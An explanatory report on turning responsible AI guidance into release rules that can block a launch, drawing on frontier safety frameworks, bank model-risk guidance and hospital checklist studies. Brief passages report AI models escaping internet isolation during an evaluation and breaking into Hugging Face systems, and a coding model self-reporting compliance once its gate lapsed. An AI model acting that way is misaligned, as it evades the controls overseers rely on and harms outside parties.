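# Turning Responsible AI Guidance into Rules That Can Block a Release

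## Background: AI guidance, releases and two meanings of "guardrail"

Responsible AI guidance consists of documents in which governments, companies and professional bodies tell the people who build AI systems what they should do, such as test for bias, protect personal data and keep a human in charge of serious decisions. Most of it has no direct power over a release. A product team can agree with all of it and still ship a system that falls short, often because nobody has to check the system and nobody has the power to refuse the release. Here, "guidance" means a document that does not by itself stop a release, and a *release guardrail* is a rule that reviewers check a release against and that can block it. The first step in turning guidance into release guardrails is to identify which kind of document one has.

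### Five kinds of document

Statements of principles are the most abstract kind of AI guidance. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, announced that its thirty-six members and six other states had agreed to adopt an AI standard made up of five principles and five recommendations to policymakers. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compares the OECD's principles with four similar lists, including one that a state-backed academy in Beijing released three days after the OECD's announcement, and finds much the same content in all of them. The OECD's five principles include "human-centred values and fairness", but a team that wants to comply has to work out for itself what that means for a particular product.

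Guidelines come closer to practice. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which turn four principles into seven requirements. Morley and colleagues' adaptation of that list includes a fallback plan for when the system runs into problems and documentation of the data behind its decisions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* covers nine processes for frontier models, the most capable ones. One is to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the matching safeguards are not in place. That is quite specific, but the government offered the processes as "promising ideas", and developers can choose whether to adopt them.

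An internal standard is a rule that a company writes for its own staff. Companies seldom publish these in full, so outsiders mostly know them from summaries such as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. A model may move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

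Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023, when the first of these policies appeared, and has been at version 3.4 since July 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve such policies. Nine had capability thresholds, but only eight stated conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, the clause that bears most directly on a release. The counts reflect the policies as of March 2025, and the policies continue to change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety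 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Finally, laws such as the European Union's AI Act bind a company whether or not it has agreed to them. OpenAI covers its legal obligations and its voluntary policy in separate documents. Its Preparedness Framework is the voluntary policy and includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices line up with the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

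One of these kinds can lead to another. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Guidelines can also develop into an internal standard. In September 2026, OpenAI published "initial guidelines" for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI wrote that such documentation should be a condition for continuing certain training runs, but that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so at that date the practice was still guidance.

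### What counts as a release

Releases include more than the public launch of a new model, which accounts for only a minority of the occasions when an AI system starts to affect somebody. They differ in who can use the system and what has changed in it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. In practice, the levels differ mainly in what the developer can take back. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group of deployers on a hosted service, because the developer can then update or shut down every copy if something goes wrong. The developer can't do this once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers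 that make up the trained model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes structured access as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its use policies, monitor what people do and revoke their access.

*Beyond Release* (2025) separates a system's availability, meaning whether people are permitted to use it, from its accessibility, meaning whether they are able to. A fully open system can still be out of reach for many of the people it affects. Adding a chat window to a model that everyone could already download greatly widens access without changing the model's availability. The number of people who can run a system matters to a reviewer because it changes how hard misuse is to manage.

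Staff-only use is also a release, and frontier developers have come to treat it as one. When OpenAI moves a model from isolated research into everyday staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk and tests the model's behaviour before allowing it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a check made only before public launch would never have applied to it.

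Limited access comes between staff use and general release. OpenAI offers stronger cyber-defence and life-science capabilities, called Daybreak and Rosalind, only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, can also go through an intermediate stage that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls shadow mode. The agent works on real inputs while the surrounding software blocks anything it tries to write or change, so the team can see how it behaves before it can do any damage. General access comes last. The number and variety of users then jump at once, and some of them want the system to cause harm.

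A new model is the most obvious kind of change, but probably the least common. Teams also update existing models, rewrite their standing instructions (the system prompt), and connect them to new tools. Suppose a shop's support chatbot answers questions about returns, and an engineer gives it the ability to issue refunds. The model is the same, but the worst thing it can do is now quite different. OpenAI's governance framework covers some of these changes. The company has to revise a model's safety report when further training changes its capabilities or a new integration raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

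*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on deployments in which several AI agents interact, is stricter and calls for fresh certification after any change to resources, model, prompt or rule. Taken literally, that would send every reworded prompt back to the reviewers, which few product teams could accept, but the reasoning is sound because test results describe only the configuration tested. The thing under review therefore needs a precise name. A *release candidate* is the exact version of the model, prompts, tools and settings that a team proposes to release, and an approval covers only that version.

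### Evaluations, red teaming and system cards

Much of the evidence about a release candidate comes from two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and frontier safety frameworks use it mainly to show whether a model is approaching a level that the developer has declared dangerous. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded from such evaluations that the company's Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The finding did not rule out a release, but it meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards.

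In red teaming, a group of evaluators searches a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways to misuse it. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the group can adapt its attacks to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading too much into a clean result, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and because the outcome depends on who the testers are, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows these conditions.

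A developer publishes a model's performance and safety results in a system card, normally alongside the release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal advisers use reports separate from the card, covering the model's capabilities and safeguards, when they recommend whether it is safe enough to deploy.

### Two meanings of "guardrail"

Of these terms, "guardrail" causes the most confusion. To most engineers it means software. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski define guardrails as filters around an AI system that prevent certain kinds of output. Their examples are keyword blocks, detectors for hate speech or threats, and restrictions on what users may ask.

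*What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), written for IBM, describes how a typical guardrail works. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scans the user's input and the system's output sentence by sentence. If it flags something, the system blocks the text or replaces it with a notice. Operators can make the classifier more sensitive, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. This kind of software is a *runtime filter*, because it acts while the system is running.

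Krantz and Jonker also use "guardrail" to cover policies, training data, access controls and monitoring, and describe AI governance as a "zeroth" guardrail that underlies the rest. This definition is so broad that a manager who asks whether a product "has guardrails" will nearly always be told yes and learn very little.

Reviewers apply a release guardrail to the whole release candidate before launch, and they can stop the product from launching. A runtime filter checks one message at a time after launch and can at most withhold a reply.

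A system can have one kind of guardrail without the other. At an imaginary bank, the customer chatbot has a runtime filter that removes abusive language and account numbers, but no release guardrail, so the product manager could put it live without asking anyone. If the chatbot politely misquotes the overdraft fee, the filter lets the answer through. The bank's loan-scoring model has no runtime filter, because it only produces a number, but it does have a release guardrail. The risk department held the model back for a month until its error rate fell below a written limit.

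The chatbot's failure is the kind that worries Burt and colleagues, who point out that inaccurate financial or medical advice, or discrimination against a protected group, can reach the user without containing a banned word. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market, so they have an interest in persuading companies that filters fall short, but their observation holds regardless. This report is about release guardrails. Runtime filters matter here mainly because a release rule can require them, along with proof that they work.

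### How the early principles disappointed their critics

The present interest in enforceable rules grew out of disappointment with AI principles. Companies, governments and academic groups published many sets of principles in the late 2010s; Morley and colleagues counted more than seventy documents in three years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed the guidelines then in circulation and found that they converged on five themes: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, the documents differed substantially on what those words meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

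Morley and colleagues saw even this fragile agreement as a foundation to build on, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought it hid real political and moral disagreement, which would surface as soon as somebody had to say what "fair" required of an actual system. He compared AI with medicine, whose four classic principles the AI lists closely resemble. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty, while a company's developers answer first to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics review committees. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas the worst a professional body could usually do to a software engineer was expel them, which left them free to go on working. A developer could therefore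 improve its reputation straight away by signing a code without clear, enforceable obligations, and take on no burden by doing so.

This is an argument by analogy and does not measure the effect of AI principles inside any company. But Mittelstadt also cited a meta-analysis of codes of ethics in general, which found that a code had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations had embedded it in their culture and actively enforced it.

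Morley and colleagues examined the tools available to engineers. They reviewed 425 sources, drawn from over a thousand search results, and sorted the tools by five principles and seven stages of development, from business case to monitoring. They found many tools for explaining a model's decisions during testing but very few for deployment, when a system goes live. The vast majority of the tools were "not actionable" because they came with little help on how to use them. The researchers acknowledged that they had probably missed tools that companies keep to themselves, since they reviewed only public material. They also warned that a team could write the principles into the business case at the start but code them out by the time the system ships.

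The critics disagreed about the remedy. Mittelstadt wanted binding accountability structures and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Morley and colleagues feared that turning their grid into fixed rules would promote ethics by "tick-box", and preferred tools that make developers stop and argue about trade-offs. Their follow-up, *Ethics as a service* (2021), repeated that worry and added that many existing tools could diagnose a problem without prescribing a solution. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed a more concrete remedy, an internal audit that compares a system with the company's own declared principles before deployment. The audit would come at the right moment, but auditors would still be measuring systems against the same principles that critics had called too vague.

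## What makes guidance enforceable

Guidance is enforceable when a team that doesn't meet it cannot ship unless someone with the authority to grant an exception does so on the record. This depends less on strong wording than on someone checking compliance and making it a condition of release. "Teams must test for bias" won't stop a release if nobody looks at the tests, but even a "should" can delay one for months when the person who approves releases requires it.

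For guidance to have this power, six conditions have to hold:

1. It contains a requirement, a statement about the system or its documentation that a reviewer can find to be unmet.
2. It has a trigger, which fixes the releases it covers and the moment of the check.
3. The team has to produce specified evidence.
4. Somebody other than the system's authors reviews that evidence.
5. A *release authority*, the person or body whose approval the release needs, can refuse it, and the release waits until they say yes.
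6. Every exception leaves a record.

This working definition has no official standing, but US bank regulators came close to it in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The guidance covered the quantitative models that banks use for decisions such as who gets a loan. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted nearly the same text in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. All three agencies replaced the guidance in April 2026, but the older text is still a detailed example of how the conditions can work inside a large company.

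### What goes wrong without each condition

A guideline that asks for a chatbot to be "appropriately accurate" is hard to enforce. A reviewer who thinks the bot makes too many mistakes has no specific failure to point to and can only argue with the team, which knows the product better and will usually win. The bank regulators expected each bank to decide in advance how much error it would accept, and to adjust or rebuild a model whose results consistently fell outside those limits. A requirement can also be enforceable without a number. For example, if the documentation must name every outside data source, a reviewer can check whether one is missing.

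A rule can block a particular release only if it specifies when it applies. The regulators wanted banks to validate a model before its first use and again after any material change. The timing of a check matters as much as its coverage. If an action becomes irreversible at deployment, a later check can only document the result. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes this point about AI systems that write and run code.

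Triggers can also fail because of how people classify a system. In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office reported on a review by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency of AI at seven large banks. Some of the banks had classified their AI models as low risk, which meant they might check those models less often and govern them less strictly. This broke no rule, because the stricter rules didn't apply to models classified that way. At AI developers, the most likely gap is systems used only by staff. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about public releases, although staff often get the most advanced systems first.

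If guidance doesn't require evidence, a reviewer has only the team's word that it was followed. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2025) describes a method for AI-assisted programming in which separate software decides whether work may move to the next phase. The AI model can request the move but cannot approve it. When one version of the tool lost the ability to enforce this, the model began reporting its own compliance, and Moreira withdrew that version. Moreira acknowledges that this is a single uncontrolled observation. It also concerns a model, but a human team filling in its own form could likewise report compliance that nobody has checked. A release gate also has to count missing evidence as a failure, because otherwise a team could pass a difficult test by not running it.

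The bank regulators called independent review "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The regulators generally expected validators to have no stake in whether a model passed, but they let developers do some of the testing if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. That seems sensible, since the people who built a system often know best where it breaks. The regulators were warier of relying on the business staff who use a model, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

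A reviewer who finds a serious problem also needs somebody with the power to act on it. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was to bar its use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. The regulators suggested that a useful sign of validators' influence was a pattern of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use, because of their findings. Any company can apply this test by asking when a reviewer last held back a release.

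The default matters too. If a release goes ahead unless somebody objects by Friday, an overworked reviewer approves it by doing nothing.

Finally, enforceable guidance needs a way to handle exceptions. Control staff at banks could let a model temporarily skip the usual validation, with safeguards such as a deadline for completing it and limits on the model's use. The bank was to list any exceptions to policy in its model inventory. Jarmak explains that a gate without exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater danger, as with an urgent security fix, and that exceptions need to be recorded because the gate otherwise becomes optional whenever pressure rises.

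### Enforceable, mandatory, published and legally binding

A rule can have any one of these four properties without the others, although people often use the words as if they went together. "Mandatory" describes what an organisation tells people to do, while "enforceable", as used here, describes what happens to the release if they don't do it.

| Example | Enforceable over a release | Mandatory | Published | Legally binding |
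|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly ethics training that nobody checks | No | Yes | No | No |
| A "recommended" test without which the release software refuses to deploy | Yes | No | No | No |
| The OECD's AI principles | No | No | Yes | No |
| A bank's private written error limit for its loan model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A consumer-protection law that an agency applies after launch | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

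Rules like the "recommended" test are easy to create by accident, as when an engineer makes a check compulsory in the software and nobody updates the handbook. Publishing a rule lets outsiders notice a breach and complain, which may make the company more careful, but publication doesn't block a release by itself.

Legal force causes the most confusion, because lawyers call a rule enforceable when a court or agency can act on it. That action usually comes after the harm. GAO gives the example of a large bank whose automated fraud detection system unlawfully froze customers' accounts, leading the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to take action in 2022. The law already applied to the bank, but the system still went live. Fear of such a penalty might well lead a bank to build a gate, but the gate would be what stops the next release.

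### Four hard cases

Compulsory training is the easiest case to judge. If a company requires every engineer to take a course on fairness but nobody checks, the course has no effect on any release. If the company refuses to deploy a system until everyone on the team has a certificate, the rule becomes enforceable, but it only enforces attendance, so a biased system built by certified engineers would still pass. A rule can meet all six conditions, and so be able to stop a release, without being a good rule.

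A harder case is a review that records a rejection while the deployment goes ahead. Jarmak illustrates this with a diagram in which a reviewer says no, the system files the answer, and the path to execution stays open. An audit of Jarmak's own approval queue found a real failure of the same kind. The queue was meant to give a person the decisions the AI agent wasn't allowed to make. But some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to apply. The system could report that an approval existed while the action bypassed the person. Such a gate can have a clear requirement, a trigger, evidence, an independent reviewer and tidy records, and still fail because a refusal doesn't stop the action. This is arguably worse than having no gate, because people believe that somebody is in control.

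Jarmak tests human gates against four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The person must be able to stop or change the action (causal power) and to get the evidence needed to understand it in time (epistemic access). They must also be free to exercise judgement, without a forced default or an unmanageable queue (self-control), and must intend and be prepared to do the job (fitting intentions). The last two are useful additions to the six conditions, because a company could meet those six on paper by giving a veto to someone with too many releases to review properly.

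Jarmak acknowledges that nobody has empirically validated the framework as a universal test. Green (2022), whom Jarmak cites, compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Code review may be more promising, because a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. A company can still test its own gate by rejecting a trial release in a contained environment and then trying every route to deployment, including with parts of the gate switched off.

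The third case is the AI Risk Management Framework (*NIST AI RMF*) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST intends both the framework and its companion Playbook of suggested actions to be voluntary, yet the framework contains something very like a release decision. MANAGE 1.1 calls for determining whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. Other items call for documented test sets and for performance results under conditions similar to real use.

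A company that follows NIST's framework will have evidence and a point at which it decides whether to release. It still has to settle which results would stop a release and who can enforce that decision. NIST recommends a contextual assessment that includes relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. This is reasonable, but it means a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any single bad result. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) instead proposes yes-or-no gates. Failing one is a *hard block*, which stops the release whatever the other results are. NIST's framework is therefore guidance, though a company could turn it into a release guardrail by adding its own limits and release authority.

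The bank guidance is the most instructive case because its force changed after fifteen years. In 2011 the regulators called it guidance and wrote "should" nearly everywhere, but they also intended supervisors to use it when assessing how banks managed their models. Problems that examiners find can lead to corrective action, and GAO reports that the OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention" about AI use since fiscal year 2020. That count covers all AI use, so it doesn't show how many banks fell short of the model-risk guidance. A bank's own validators held models back, and examiners did not normally approve each one. The validators had more standing to block a model because an examiner might later ask whether they had.

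The agencies changed this on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The new text also loosens the timing of validation, which "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can start using a model earlier if it takes suitable precautions. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the examiners' handbook booklet on the subject and promised a request for information on banks' use of AI.

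The 2026 text is guidance when judged by the six conditions. But a bank whose internal policy still forbids using an unvalidated model has the same gate as before, although it has lost one of its reasons for keeping that gate.

### The argument for converting guidance into guardrails

The case for conversion is easier to assess with its premises set out separately:

1. Some systems that fall short of good guidance will harm people outside the company if they ship.
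2. The team that wants to ship gains from the release and bears little of that harm.
3. Under deadline pressure, teams in that position will sometimes set advice aside.
4. A rule that meets the six conditions can hold a release back even when its team wants to go ahead.
5. Some of the harm is much harder to undo after release than to prevent before it.
6. For some guidance, the harm that a gate would prevent outweighs the cost of running it, including the cost of delaying good releases.

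Companies should therefore turn the guidance covered by the sixth premise into release guardrails, but it doesn't follow that they should convert all their guidance.

The first two premises need little defence. The second is close to Mittelstadt's point that a company's developers answer first to shareholders, and it also applies to reviewers. According to Jarmak, reviewers choose to skim because checking a change properly takes far more effort than clicking "approve", and the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

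The third is an empirical claim about how people behave. Amin and colleagues write that developers profess moral commitment and then routinely bypass voluntary rules as a release deadline approaches. They also promote their own gate framework, so their statement is better treated as an argument than as proof. Experiments on written rules and checklists provide more direct evidence.

The fourth point is true only of gates that work, and Jarmak's queue shows that even a careful builder can easily be wrong about whether a gate works. The fifth is clearest for downloadable models, because their developers can't take back the copies. It is much weaker for a hosted product that an engineer can switch off in a minute. Most of the real disagreement is about the sixth.

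### The case for leaving some guidance advisory

Some risks have no good measure yet. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and harms to human rights are hard to estimate clearly, and that nobody has the historical data to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system. A score can make such estimates look more precise than they are. It is also unclear how to add such different risks together, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A company that still insists on a number may confidently approve the release of dangerous systems.

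One reply is that a requirement can concern what the team did about the uncertainty. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a bank that could not properly validate a model, for example because it had too little data, was to document the gap, tell users and senior managers about it, and mitigate the uncertainty with other controls. An AI developer could similarly require a team to get a written assessment from an outside expert or to limit access to a small group until it knows more, and a reviewer could check whether the team had done either. This answers only part of the objection, because a company that completes all these steps may still ship something harmful. Nobody can yet write a pass mark for "does not erode public trust", so guidance on that subject should probably remain advisory for now.

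Box-ticking may also crowd out judgement, which Morley and colleagues feared would happen with fixed rules. Jarmak describes one way this could happen in software, where passing a set of automated tests can itself become a sign of trustworthiness and speed up approval, even when the new risk lies in something the tests don't cover. Ziosi and colleagues are similarly concerned that safety cases, which cannot rule out unknown risks, may leave people feeling safer than they are.

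A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box without looking. For a change to access permissions, Jarmak suggests asking instead which boundary changed, and which refused request shows that it still holds. A reviewer can get that wrong, but will find it hard to answer without examining the change. A gate can also require judgement by having a named person write down their reasons. A team has limited attention and will give it first to whatever can block the release, which is a good reason to have few blocking requirements and to discuss the broader principles without setting a pass mark.

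Uniform review also burdens low-risk products. A tool that suggests titles for meeting notes doesn't need as much scrutiny as a loan model, and reviewing both equally makes the review of the loan model worse. Jarmak argues that when every action gets the same depth of human review, growing volume leads reviewers to skim, queues to stall or teams to weaken the gate. Even a check that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million of them. Jarmak also cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on spotting covert misbehaviour by AI agents. Sending people only selected cases improved the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms, because the same people had more time for each suspicious case. That reason probably applies to release reviews too, but the experiment did not involve them, so the size of the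 gain may differ.

The trigger can limit the full gate to products whose failure would be serious. The 2026 bank guidance takes this approach. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that judges a model immaterial may need only to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material. But somebody has to decide which products are low risk, and the team that wants to ship would prefer that label. The banks that classed their AI models as low risk show how much can depend on the label. A company that exempts low-risk products should therefore have somebody outside the team check the label, with the power to reject it.

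## Whether written rules and checklists change what people do

People who argue for release guardrails assume that teams under deadline pressure sometimes set advice aside, and that a rule that can block a release works better. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on AI releases. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a code of ethics, hospital checklists, and interviews and surveys of people who work on AI products.

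### Reading a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, by showing it to some people and not to others. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations. In one, they could either copy data to a personal drive and continue developing at home or stay late at work.

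The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because with about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 59% of those who didn't, and the researchers could not tell that gap from chance. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a one-line reminder. Participants reported intentions, and none had a real product to ship. McNamara and colleagues also cite earlier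 experiments in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

Students who recognised a situation modelled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal did stand out, because none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing. This may mean a vivid example teaches more than a general principle, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

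This evidence suggests that asking developers to read a document does little to change what they do. That is consistent with the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cited on codes without enforcement, though the experiment didn't test the effect of adding enforcement.

### Three hospital checklists

Medicine offers better evidence because hospitals count deaths and infections, so researchers don't have to rely on what staff say they do. The best-known study is *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). Eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to confirm each item aloud. The items included the patient's identity, known allergies and the count of sponges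 and needles.

The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The pilot sites had a local project leader, support from management and a full-time data collector. Haynes and colleagues did not report whether a missed item ever held up an operation.

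The reason for the improvement is unclear. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and staff carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. One hospital already did so for 94% of its patients and hardly changed, but its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings improved teamwork there. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but staff without an observer still knew about the study.

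A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations during three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, leaving a gap around the change. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that.

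Under the third checklist, a colleague was to stop any clinician who skipped a step while placing a catheter in a large vein, except in an emergency. The checklist covered five practices, including washing hands and cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to reduce infections from these catheters. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for hospital size and teaching status.

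| Study | Why staff used the checklist | What followed a missed step | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Pilot project with management support | No stopping rule reported | Deaths 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Compulsory public reporting | A lower published score, if the hospital recorded the lapse | Deaths 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Units volunteered | A colleague stopped the procedure, except in an emergency | Mean infection rate 7.7 to 1.4 |

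The studies in the table differ in too many ways besides the type of rule to show that a voluntary checklist works, a compulsory one fails and a power to stop works best.

### What could explain the different results

Most surgical teams in Ontario may not have followed the checklist properly. The ministry required hospitals to report whether teams used it, and a hospital can report 98% while its teams rush through the items. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that the Harvard physician Lucian Leape doubted compliance was really so high in an editorial published with the Ontario study. Urbach and colleagues also considered poor adherence a possible explanation. They cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became compulsory, teams completed it in full for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it.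 The checklist may not be the reason, because teams may skip items most often in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

Leape also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear. That is hard to reconcile with the results from the pilot hospitals, where Haynes and colleagues found a large improvement even though they started collecting data in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer periods and got results similar to those for three months.

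The patients differed too. Most of the Ontario operations were planned, and 61% were day surgery, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the pilot study, the fall in deaths was clearest in the poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been chance. However, complications did fall significantly in those four hospitals, but not in Ontario. Measurement may explain part of that difference, because the pilot study used trained data collectors while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications.

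The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out the near-halving of deaths found in the pilot study, but checklists may still have a modest benefit, which would be worthwhile for such a cheap measure. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies of the same checklist, also found mixed results.

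### Why the studies cannot isolate the power to stop

Permission to interrupt a colleague was only one of several changes in the Michigan units. Each unit named a doctor and a nurse as team leaders, and both received training and coaching. Staff put the necessary supplies on a single cart, discussed every day whether a patient still needed the catheter, and regularly saw their unit's infection figures. The researchers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 56 of the 67 hospitals stocked it. The units also started a wider safety programme around the same time.

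A before-and-after comparison measures only the change in the infection rate under all these measures combined. Any of them could have contributed to that change, as could a trend that had already begun, and no analysis of the combined change can show how much came from the power to stop. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the components. They also didn't measure how well staff followed the five practices, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before the change, though the units with complete data showed a similar improvement.

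Later research has made it more likely that the programme as a whole worked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme, in which those using it improved faster than the general trend. It also objects to the habit of crediting Michigan's success to the checklist alone. Because the trial tested the whole programme, it doesn't show how much the power to stop added.

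To find that out, researchers would have to give every unit the same checklist, training and supplies, and then choose at random which units could also stop a procedure. They would have to compare infections, not just count the stops, because a doctor who expects a colleague to step in may wash their hands without being told. The power to stop a procedure could therefore prevent many infections, or none, even if staff almost never use it.

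One programme's success doesn't permanently solve the problem, either. *Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* notes that infection rates in intensive care units remain high even though the preventive practices are well established.

### What happens in AI companies

Most research on AI teams relies on what people say about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and nine included participants from Asia. The paper found that companies had adopted more toolkits, guidelines and policies and responsible AI work had become more routine, but staff still often lacked training and support from their organisations. These studies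 can show where release reviews get stuck, but they provide little evidence of how many harmful releases a review prevents.

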